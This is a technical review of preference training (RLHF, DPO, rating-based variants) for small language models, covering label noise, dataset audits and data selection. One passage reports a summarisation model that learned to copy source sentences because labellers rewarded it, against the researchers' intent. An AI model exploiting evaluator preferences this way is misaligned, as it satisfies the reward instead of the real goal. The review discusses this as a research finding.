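# Fine-tuning small language models with human preferences: data quality, computing cost and generalisation

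## How preference training works, and what is different about a small model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it writes a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. After this stage, the model can continue a passage fluently but often answers questions badly. Later, in preference training, people, or models used in their place, compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they picked.

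A small language model is one with few parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Sources disagree on how few. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of putting such a model into a mobile game, sets the limit at about 3 billion. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) cites upper bounds of roughly 5 to 10 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and answers one user quickly enough, which in 2025 included most models under 10 billion. Here the term means a model of up to about 4 billion parameters. Much of the evidence comes from models of 7 to 9 billion and may not apply to models of 1 billion, so the larger models serve only as a comparison.

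People train small models mostly to run them where a large one will not fit. Google's Chrome browser ships with Gemini Nano, which summarises text locally, and Apple Intelligence runs models on the device (*As We May Search*, 2026). A model on the phone can work with private messages without sending them to a server, and the provider does not have to pay for the server. *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives both as advantages of models with 1 or 3 billion parameters. Running locally does not guarantee privacy, however, since logs and telemetry can still reveal private information, as *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) points out. The position paper on agentic AI estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve per query than one of 70 to 175 billion. That estimate is a rough guide at best, because a 7-billion-parameter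 model is above the small range and the paper advocates small models.

Small models are less reliable than larger ones. *Less Is More* describes safeguards for a small model that was meant to produce short structured output but could wrap it in stray formatting, translate the field names into another language, stop mid-token, or fill a valid structure with wrong values. Developers who cannot use a larger model have to improve the small one's behaviour through training.

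### A reward model, then reinforcement learning

The classical method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model is trained to imitate given responses. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to supply demonstrations and judgements, and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT.

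Next, the SFT model writes two or more responses to each prompt, and labellers say which they prefer. A prompt with a chosen and a rejected response is a preference pair. Labellers compare responses instead of scoring them because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In their synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

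The pairs then go into training a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that turns its output into a single number. The link between that number and the labellers' choices is a formula that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

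Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r$ the reward, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the formula predicts a 50% chance that a labeller picks either. If one reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance of picking that response is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs. Because the formula uses only the difference between rewards, adding ten points to the reward of every response to a given prompt would not change any prediction.

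Reinforcement learning comes last. The model in training is now the policy, and a frozen copy of the SFT model is the reference model. The policy writes responses to further prompts (about 31,000 of them in the work of Ouyang and colleagues), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of whatever scored well, while clipping each update so that the policy does not lurch. The quantity it maximises is

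$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training text. Ziegler and colleagues explain that, without the penalty, a policy trained to maximise a sentiment score would write incoherent passages that score well. The penalty also discourages the policy from always producing the same high-scoring answer. PPO also needs a value network, which estimates how much reward to expect. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, made the policy, the reward model and the value network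 the same size. With the reference model, that makes four networks, and the memory they require is a large part of why simpler methods are appealing.

### How DPO removes the reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the reward model by using the exact solution to the objective above. For any reward $r$, the best policy is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted by its exponentiated reward.

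$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so it is far too expensive to compute, and on the face of it the solution is useless. But the equation also runs backwards, from the policy to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

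Now put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of the policy and the reference model, and the policy can train on that directly. This is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(c_w - c_l)\big), \qquad c_i = \log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

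Here $c_w$ is the change in the chosen response's log-probability from the reference model to the policy, and $c_l$ is the same change for the rejected response. Averaged over the pairs, this is an ordinary classification loss on a fixed dataset. Training requires neither samples from the policy nor a value network. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the reward margin, which measures how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does.

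An invented pair shows the arithmetic. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, the chosen response explains how air scatters light, and the rejected one claims that the sky reflects the sea. Set $\beta$ to 0.1, the value in the DPO runs of *Users as Annotators* (2025). The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and some way into training the numbers might look like this:

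| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen (scattering) | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected (the sea) | −38 | −45 | −7 |

The changes differ by 9, so the reward margin is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. Since $\sigma(0.9)$ is about 0.71, the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.71$, or about 0.34. When training began, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was zero and the loss was $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69.

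DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently orders badly. The weight is $\sigma$ of the negative margin, so at the margin of 0.9 in this example it has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.29, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. If the labeller had marked the two responses the wrong way round, the margin would be −0.9 and the weight 0.71. A mislabelled pair therefore gets the most weight when the policy already strongly favours the correct response.

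The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely. Suppose the policy's log-probabilities were −45 for the chosen response and −50 for the rejected one. The changes would be −3 and −12, the difference would still be 9, and the loss would be the same, although the policy would be less likely to give the chosen response than it was before training. The loss also doesn't control which other responses gain the probability that these two lose.

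### Who writes the responses, and who labels them

These formulas don't depend on the number of parameters, so a model with 1 billion parameters can use the same loss as one with 100 billion. The inputs to the loss differ, and for a small model many of them come from larger models.

On-policy data consists of responses that the model in training wrote itself, while off-policy data comes from other models or from people. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model writes both responses, which makes the data on-policy at least at the start. But they expected practitioners to reuse public datasets, and they did so themselves when they trained Pythia-2.8B, a model of 2.8 billion parameters, on 170,000 dialogues whose responses came from an unidentified large model. To narrow the mismatch between the reference model and the model that wrote the responses, they first fine-tuned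 Pythia on the chosen responses and used the result as the reference model.

Developers also commonly mix on-policy and off-policy responses. For LFM2, a family of compact models for on-device use, the developers combined responses from their own SFT model with off-policy ones and broke ties in favour of their own model's responses, according to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). Online DPO samples new pairs of responses from the current policy during training; *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) uses it as a baseline. If the Bradley-Terry formula described preferences perfectly, the source of the responses would not change the optimum. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes this invariance as fragile and shows that, under some preference structures, on-policy sampling makes the policy more extreme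 and less varied.

Going by the datasets in common use rather than a count, AI judges now label most of the open preference data that small models train on. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, one of the standard sets. For LFM2, a jury of language models scored the responses, and the highest-scoring was taken as chosen and the lowest as rejected, which produced about 700,000 conversations. Some sets still have human labels, including the HelpSteer series, but in papers on small models "human preferences" often refers to a larger model's estimate of what people prefer.

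Preference labels from an LLM are not obviously worse than labels from people. In a comparison of summaries from 6-billion-parameter models, Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 67 to 70% of judgements, depending on its instructions, while people agreed with each other on 65%. Human labels can be very inconsistent. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with their hired labellers on only 38% of the sentiment questions and 46% of the summaries. An LLM judge, however, can introduce consistent biases of its own. Given a simple prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Researchers often also use an LLM judge to measure the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the trained model's response to a fixed opponent's. If that judge is similar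 to the one that labelled the training data, a higher win rate could reflect their shared biases rather than better responses.

### Small models came first

Preference training has been used on small models for as long as on large ones. Ziegler and colleagues used only 5,000 comparisons to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. People preferred the results to those of the model without preference training 88% of the time for the cheerful style and 86% for the descriptive one.

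In summarisation, by contrast, the model had mostly learned to copy after 60,000 comparisons. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers liked the results, and on the Reddit posts they preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases. The training had therefore produced what the labellers preferred, but not what the researchers had intended. The labellers' instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check and usually true.

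Stiennon and colleagues treated this as a problem of data quality. They collected labels in batches, stayed in close contact with the labellers, and got them to agree with the researchers 77% of the time. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only with supervised learning. Part of the gain came from summary length, since controlling for it lowered the preference-trained models' scores by about 5 points. Scale also helped, as their 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still.

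The best-known result comes from Ouyang and colleagues, whose labellers preferred the responses of a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The small model had had both SFT and preference training and GPT-3 had had neither, so the result cannot be credited to preference training alone. Ouyang and colleagues also stressed that they had fitted the model to the tastes of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and they reported an "alignment tax", a loss of other abilities, in their preference-trained models.

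DPO has also worked on a small model, Pythia-2.8B. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO-trained model's responses improved on the chosen responses in the test split of its training dataset. None of the other methods that needed a similar amount of computing achieved this.

### What is still in dispute

So preference training can work at this size. Whether it is worth doing depends first on how much memory, computation and labelling it needs, since people who want a small model often have little hardware. It also depends on whether the gains hold on prompts and domains outside the training data, and under a different judge. Rafailov and colleagues left that open in 2023 after a single test on news articles. They also wondered whether a slight late decline in their results was over-optimisation, the point past which more preference training makes the true quality worse. For a small model, over-optimisation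 and the alignment tax are both part of a broader question about which abilities the training removes.

The results of preference training depend heavily on the data, and researchers disagree about what to prioritise. Some focus on removing label noise, meaning pairs in which the response marked as chosen is not the better one. Others think that even a correctly labelled pair is wasted if the model is too small to learn from it, so they would select pairs by their difficulty for that particular model. A third view is that the model learns from the difference in quality between the two responses, and that the quality of the chosen response matters much less. A fourth is that the small model should learn from responses it wrote itself rather than from those of larger models. These views are hard to test separately. For instance, dropping every pair on which two judges disagree removes noisy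 labels, but it also removes many pairs whose responses are similar in quality.

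## The case for cleaner preference labels

The DPO loss does not account for wrong labels, so if a labeller marks the worse response as chosen, training pushes the model towards it. Advocates of cleaner labels believe that wrong and arbitrary labels are the main obstacle to good preference training. They recommend that developers check their existing pairs before collecting more or trying a new algorithm.

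Djuhera and colleagues argue that a pair whose chosen response is clearly better pushes the model strongly in a consistent direction, while near-ties and reversed labels produce weak or conflicting pushes, so part of the training cancels out. They call a pair coherent if the chosen response earns the higher reward, and they want developers to remove incoherent pairs before training.

There is also reason to expect noisy labels to harm small models more. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) argue in *SmolLM2*, their account of how Hugging Face built a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that small models are more sensitive to noisy data and have little capacity to spare for incidental facts. But their argument is about pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token, and noise in preference labels could have a different effect.

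### Where bad labels come from

Some labels are plain mistakes and others record a close call. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, give each kind a formula. For mistakes, every label flips with the same probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the pair. For close calls, the labeller picks the better response with probability

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)}{\omega}\right)$$

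where $r^*$ is the true reward and $\omega$ measures how uncertain the labeller is. With $\omega$ at 1 this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and a labeller comparing two responses whose rewards differ by only 0.2 is right 55% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

Human preference labels contain many errors and many disagreements. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular set of dialogues with human judgements, are noisy. But when two people disagree about a pair of responses, it isn't always clear that either has made a mistake. They may want different things from a response, and then further checking won't produce a label that suits both.

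AI judges add errors of their own. For the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored responses from 17 language models, and it often gave two responses to the same prompt identical scores, which made the choice between them arbitrary. Its creators reported that the labels agreed with people 59 to 68% of the time, according to Djuhera and colleagues. Random mistakes partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, doesn't.

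Other pairs contain responses of similar quality, including most pairs in HelpSteer, a small dataset with human scores. In Code-Preference-Pairs, a programming dataset, some pairs have functionally identical code, and the chosen version only has extra comments. Vague prompts make this worse, because if a prompt leaves out what the user wants, there may be no fact about which response is better. An AI judge rated 35% of HelpSteer's prompts as average or poorer.

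### An audit of five open datasets

To find out how common such pairs are in practice, Djuhera and colleagues checked five open datasets in November 2025. TuluDPO, the largest, has 272,898 pairs from many sources. UltraFeedback has over 60,000 prompts, Code-Preference-Pairs over 55,000 pairs, ORPO (named after a training method) 44,218 pairs, and HelpSteer 10,681 prompts. The researchers scored both responses in every pair with FsfairX, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, to check whether the response marked as chosen got the higher score. A second model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated the prompts for clarity and difficulty and sorted them by topic.

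In four of the five datasets, FsfairX's rankings matched the stated preference in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The match rate was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because its creators made the rejected responses by inserting bugs into working code, and a bug is easier to spot than a small difference in helpfulness.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 20 to 30% of the labels are wrong, because reward models make mistakes too. Suppose FsfairX identifies the better response in a share $a$ of pairs, a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. The two then agree in a share

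$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon$$

of pairs. If the observed agreement is 75% and FsfairX is never wrong, then 25% of the labels are wrong. If FsfairX is right 90% of the time, the figure drops to 19%, and at 80% it drops to 8%. An accuracy of 80% would not be unusually low, since the reward model that UltraFeedback's creators trained managed 66 to 71%.

The errors may also be related, which would bias the audit the other way. FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback, and TuluDPO contains many UltraFeedback prompts. If FsfairX learned GPT-4's biases from that data, its scores would match some wrong labels. A second reward model, Skywork, produced broadly similar distributions of reward differences on TuluDPO and ORPO. That makes it less likely that the result is specific to FsfairX, but it can't reveal mistakes that both reward models share.

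A better test is to drop the disputed pairs, retrain and see whether the model improves. Djuhera and colleagues did this for each of the five datasets with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and scored the results on 14 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions. The average score rose in all ten comparisons, by between 0.46 and 1.54 points. With Llama and UltraFeedback, for example, it rose from 51.39 to 52.85. The models improved despite losing a fifth or more of their training data, which is good evidence that the disputed pairs were harmful, whether their labels were wrong or merely arbitrary. But both models are above the small range, and the researchers did not run this test on a smaller one.

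Another experiment tested whether it was better to select pairs by a large reward gap or by correct order. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset of human judgements, keeping only pairs with a large reward gap lowered the average by 1.08 points for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. Keeping every correctly ordered pair raised it by 0.72 and 0.37 points respectively. These results, again from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, favour selecting pairs for clean labels over selecting them for large reward gaps.

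### What UltraMix kept and what it gained

Djuhera and colleagues then built their own dataset, UltraMix, from the other five. They kept a pair only if the prompt was rated good or excellent and harder than "very easy", and if FsfairX scored the chosen response above the rejected one. Next they dropped the pairs whose chosen responses had the lowest rewards, removing the bottom quarter from four of the datasets and the bottom 80% from the programming set so that code would not dominate. After removing duplicate prompts, they had 170,000 pairs.

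This strict version had modest success with the larger models, beating TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, on all four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also beat TuluDPO on two of the four small models (OLMo-2-1B and Instella-3B) but did worse on the other two (SmolLM2-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B). The filter had also removed useful material, and both Llama and Qwen were worse at programming and following instructions than when trained on TuluDPO.

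So the researchers put back 17,000 pairs, mostly to strengthen mathematics and programming, and then another 3,000 whose prompts asked for information or reasoning, even if those prompts were only of average quality. The final dataset has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and 81% of them came from TuluDPO. All eight models scored higher with this dataset than with TuluDPO, by 1.8 to 2.5 points for the larger models and 1.1 to 1.3 for the small ones.

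Cleaner labels seem to explain only part of that gain. When the researchers built the mixture without the check on preference order, Llama's score fell from 56.04 to 52.86 and Qwen's from 62.05 to 58.79, both worse than with plain TuluDPO. But when they used that check and no other filter, the scores were lower still, at 51.74 and 57.77. This is somewhat at odds with the earlier result, in which the same check improved every dataset they applied it to separately. The most likely explanation is that correct labels help within a given set of prompts but can't make up for a poor choice of prompts. If so, topic mix and prompt quality matter about as much as label noise, which is a weaker claim than the one the case for cleaner labels starts from.

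Another limit is that all 14 benchmarks have answers that a program can check. UltraMix improves models' performance on these tests, but the study didn't measure whether people, or an LLM judge, prefer the resulting responses.

### Small models and the choice of dataset

If small models are more sensitive to bad preference data, the choice of dataset should affect them more. The per-model results from Djuhera and colleagues allow a rough check. The table gives each model's average score over the 14 benchmarks before preference training, after training on the worst and best of the five original datasets, and after training on UltraMix. The spread is the best score minus the worst among the original datasets.

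| Model | Before | Worst dataset | Best dataset | Spread | UltraMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33.29 | 34.99 | 37.63 | 2.64 | 38.74 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 34.04 | 32.63 | 35.31 | 2.68 | 36.57 |
| Instella-3B | 43.53 | 43.69 | 45.59 | 1.90 | 46.88 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 46.61 | 45.69 | 50.87 | 5.18 | 52.04 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.04 | 45.78 | 48.27 | 2.49 | 50.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.55 | 57.02 | 59.56 | 2.54 | 62.05 |
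| Apertus-8B | 44.90 | 45.06 | 47.66 | 2.60 | 49.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.09 | 50.16 | 53.96 | 3.80 | 56.04 |

The average spread is 3.10 points for the four small models and 2.86 for the four larger ones, but this is not evidence that small models are more sensitive. The difference is entirely due to SmolLM3-3B, without which the small models' average is 2.41. Instella-3B has the smallest spread of all eight models.

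Even a wider gap couldn't show this cleanly, because the researchers kept the training settings fixed for each model but varied them between models. OLMo-2-1B had a learning rate five times higher than Llama's and a $\beta$ of 0.5, while every other model had a $\beta$ of 5. SmolLM2 went through the data twice and the others once. The models had also learned from different SFT data. Each combination of model and dataset has only one score, so the size of the random variation is unknown.

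Some benchmarks were also so hard for the smallest models that the spread in scores would be small whatever the quality of the data. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, SmolLM2-1.7B scored 1.22% before preference training and never more than 2.44% afterwards. Ben Allal and colleagues report 28.1% for their finished version of the model, so the two groups must have tested it very differently.

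The table does show one difference between the sizes. Five of the 20 runs on small models with the original datasets ended with a lower average than the model had before preference training, while none of the 20 runs on larger models did. This could mean that bad data harms small models more easily. However, all five failures were on SmolLM2 and SmolLM3, both from Hugging Face, while OLMo-2-1B and Instella-3B improved with every dataset. Something about how Hugging Face trains its models would explain the pattern equally well.

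The spread between datasets is a poor measure of sensitivity to label noise because the datasets also differ in size and topic. TuluDPO, for example, is about 25 times as large as HelpSteer. Code-Preference-Pairs had the fewest disputed labels according to FsfairX, but it produced the lowest average for three of the eight models, presumably because it contains only code.

### The disagreement over UltraFeedback

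Two groups trained the same small model on the same dataset and seem to have reached opposite conclusions. For the preference stage of SmolLM2-1.7B, Ben Allal and colleagues tried several public datasets with AI-generated labels, including UltraFeedback, UltraInteract, Capybara and ORCA. They found UltraFeedback the most consistently useful and trained the released model on it with DPO. They also used it for their models with 135 and 360 million parameters. In the appendix by Djuhera and colleagues, however, training SmolLM2-1.7B on UltraFeedback lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 49.46 to 48.65 and barely changed its overall average.

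The recipes were nearly the same except for $\beta$. Both groups went through the data twice, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, batches of 128 pairs and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Ben Allal and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 with the ordinary DPO loss, while Djuhera and colleagues set it to 5 with a loss that divides each log-probability by the length of the response. When both responses are 100 tokens long, a $\beta$ of 5 on the average per token equals a $\beta$ of 0.05 on the total, a tenth of the value in the original recipe. A lower $\beta$ penalises the model less for moving away from the reference model, so the second recipe could have allowed more drift and some loss of knowledge, although nobody has tested whether it did.

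But the conflict may not exist. For the six models other than Llama and Qwen, the main table in the paper by Djuhera and colleagues and the detailed tables in its appendix swap the overall scores for ORPO and UltraFeedback. One set of labels must be wrong. If the appendix is right, UltraFeedback lowered SmolLM2's MMLU score to 48.65 and raised its overall average by 0.01 points. If the main table is right, the columns in the appendix need swapping, and UltraFeedback raised the MMLU score slightly, to 49.63, and the overall average by 1.09. The paper's text ranks UltraFeedback above ORPO, which fits the main table. (The spreads in the table above are the same either way.)

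Ben Allal and colleagues reported gains on MATH, on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but did not claim one on MMLU. MATH and MMLU-Pro are among the 14 benchmarks, and SmolLM2 improved on both in each column. In the UltraFeedback column, MMLU-Pro rose from 18.54 to 18.98 and MATH from 4.46 to 5.44. So the two groups agree wherever they measured the same thing, and the fall on MMLU is too doubtful to count against UltraFeedback. The two groups also compared UltraFeedback with different datasets, since Ben Allal and colleagues do not list TuluDPO among those they tried.

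### How much random noise training can absorb

Wrong labels need not ruin a model, even if they make up a quarter of the data. At the start of DPO every reward margin is zero, so all pairs carry the same weight. If a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in a group of similar pairs is wrong, the correct labels push the model towards the right ordering with strength $1-\varepsilon$ and the wrong ones push it away with strength $\varepsilon$, leaving a net push of $1-2\varepsilon$. With 10% noise, four-fifths of the push remains, and with 25% noise, half does. If the model can't tell the pairs in the group apart and training continues until the loss is as low as possible, the margin settles at $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.2 with 10% noise and 1.1 with 25%. The margin shrinks as noise increases, but the model still orders the pairs correctly until half the labels are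 wrong.

Im and Li prove a result of this kind for DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. What they bound is the risk, meaning the share of new pairs that the trained model puts in the wrong order. Informally, the theorem is that if

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; 0.5 - C\,\Big(1 + \frac{2}{\gamma}\Big)\sqrt{(\log N)/N}$$

then, with high probability,

$$\text{risk} \le c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

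Here $N$ is the number of training pairs, $C$ and $c$ are constants, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the model's embedding of a prompt, which is the list of numbers it uses to represent the text internally. $\gamma$ measures how tightly those embeddings cluster. The noise rate $\varepsilon$ appears only in the condition, so more noise does not loosen the guarantee as long as the rate stays below the threshold. The threshold gets closer to one half as the dataset grows, with the square root falling from 0.083 for 1,000 pairs to 0.011 for 100,000.

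The assumptions are strict. Prompts fall into two groups, and the embeddings in each group cluster around a single direction on a sphere, with the two directions far enough apart. Each response is a single token, and the right token for one group is the wrong one for the other. Labels flip independently, and training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Im and Li checked the embedding assumption on Llama-3.1-8B and found it reasonable, at least for short statements about a model's own attitudes. Real preference data is much messier, with responses of several hundred tokens.

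For poorly separated prompts, however, the number of pairs needed to withstand noise grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, up to logarithmic factors. Judging by the $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ factor alone, 25% noise multiplies the requirement by 4 and 40% noise by 25. The theorem also covers only random errors. A judge that always prefers longer answers doesn't flip labels independently, and a larger dataset would only teach the model that preference more reliably.

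The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, but it can matter indirectly, because separation depends on the model as well as the data. Im and Li tested this by flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels, in steps of 5 percentage points, and training three models at each level. The models were Llama-3.2-3B and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with instruction tuning and one without. They used statements expressing two attitudes, a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades (bargains with agents that one can't communicate with), and averaged ten runs for each setting.

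For both attitudes, the 3-billion-parameter model separated the two groups of statements least well, and the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model separated them best. The distance between the groups' average embeddings followed the same order. For the desire to remove precautions, which was the harder attitude to separate, the distance was 3.3 in the 3-billion-parameter model, 5.1 in the other larger model and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned one. These raw distances also depend on the overall scale of each model's embeddings.

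This is direct evidence that a smaller model can be more vulnerable to wrong labels, and it is better evidence than the spreads between datasets because only the noise varied within each model. But it compares one small model with two larger related models, on a task close to yes-or-no classification. The instruction-tuned model also did better than the untuned one of the same size, so size isn't the only factor. A developer with a 1-billion-parameter model might get some of the same protection against wrong labels from better SFT.

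### Adding ratings to the pairs

Filtering treats every pair as either good or bad, although many labels are correct by a small amount. A preference label records which response is better but not by how much. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose keeping the pairs and adding the gap between the two responses' ratings. Their first method, RDPO, subtracts that gap inside the DPO loss:

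$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\Delta_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta_{\hat r}\right)$$

The first term, $\beta\Delta_\theta$, is the usual reward margin, and $\Delta_{\hat r}$ is the rating of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A smaller value of the setting $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings.

The pair about the blue sky had a margin of 0.9, and DPO gave it a weight of 0.29. Suppose a judge rated the explanation about scattering 8 and the one about the sea 3. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\beta_1$ at 1, the loss subtracts 0.5 from the margin, and the weight rises to 0.40. A pair with a large difference in quality therefore keeps more influence on training. Had the judge reversed the ratings, contradicting the label, the weight would fall to 0.20. RDPO reduces the weight of a suspicious pair, whereas UltraMix would delete it.

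A second method, ML-RDPO, leaves the DPO loss as it is and adds a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta) + \frac{(\Delta_{\hat r} - \beta\Delta_\theta)^2}{2V}$$

The penalty pulls the margin towards the rating gap, which deals with near-identical responses. Under DPO, the loss on a single pair keeps falling as its margin grows, even if the two responses are equally good. With ML-RDPO and $V$, the assumed variance of the ratings, set to 1, the margin for a pair with equal ratings settles at 0.40.

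Viano and colleagues also prove that accurate ratings make learning faster. The known guarantee for DPO contains a factor of $e^{4R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible true reward, and ratings remove that exponential dependence. The result still holds if the ratings contain some error. It assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy for any bounded reward, which is a strong assumption for a small model.

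In the researchers' comparison of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B), RDPO had the highest average win rate against the reference model, followed by ML-RDPO. Both did better than plain DPO and a method that used only ratings. The researchers tried five values of $\beta_1$ and $V$ on Zephyr-7B and reused the best for the other two models because they were similar in size. Those values are not a safe default for a model with 1 billion parameters.

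The benefit also depends on where the ratings come from. Viano and colleagues regard GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback as fairly reliable, while Djuhera and colleagues treat the same scores as a source of noise. If the preference labels were derived from those scores, the chosen response never has the lower rating, so a developer can use the ratings to find near-ties but not pairs in the wrong order. Finding those pairs would require a second judge's ratings, which means another round of labelling.

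## The case for matching preference data to the model's capacity

A model may learn nothing useful from a preference pair even when the label is correct. In Argilla's dpo-mix-7k, a dataset of about 7,000 preference pairs, one prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response gives the right answer and the rejected one gives a wrong answer. A model that can't add numbers of that length has no way to learn why the chosen response is better. Training still pushes it towards that response, so it may memorise the pair or pick up on an irrelevant difference such as length. Smaller models seem especially prone to relying on such differences.

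On this view, the quality of a preference pair depends on the model being trained on it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They argue that preference pairs vary in difficulty, that the hardest ones make a model worse, and that larger models can handle harder pairs. If they are right, cleaning the labels isn't enough, and a dataset that suits a model with 8 billion parameters may be too hard for one with 1 billion.

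### Measuring difficulty

Gao and colleagues wanted a measure of difficulty that came from the model's behaviour rather than from anyone's opinion of the prompts. They began with the learned step, the point in training after which the model reliably tells the two responses apart. If $m_t$ is the reward margin on a pair at step $t$, the learned step is

$$\min\{\,t^* : m_t > 0.4 \text{ for every } t > t^*\,\}$$

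They computed it only for pairs held out of training, since a model might learn a training pair early simply because the pair came up early.

Researchers tracked 300 held-out preference pairs from UltraFeedback across 40 training runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each run used a different random seed and a different subset of the training data, yet each model learned the pairs in much the same order every time. It learned some almost at once and others only after more than 900 steps. Difficulty therefore seems to be a stable property of a pair for a given model.

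Finding the learned step means testing every pair after every update, which is far too slow for a whole dataset. Validation loss, the DPO loss on a pair the model hasn't trained on, is a substitute that needs less computing. Gao and colleagues split the dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the half it hadn't seen. They did this three times and averaged the three scores for each pair. The correlation between average validation loss and average learned step was above 0.92 for all four models.

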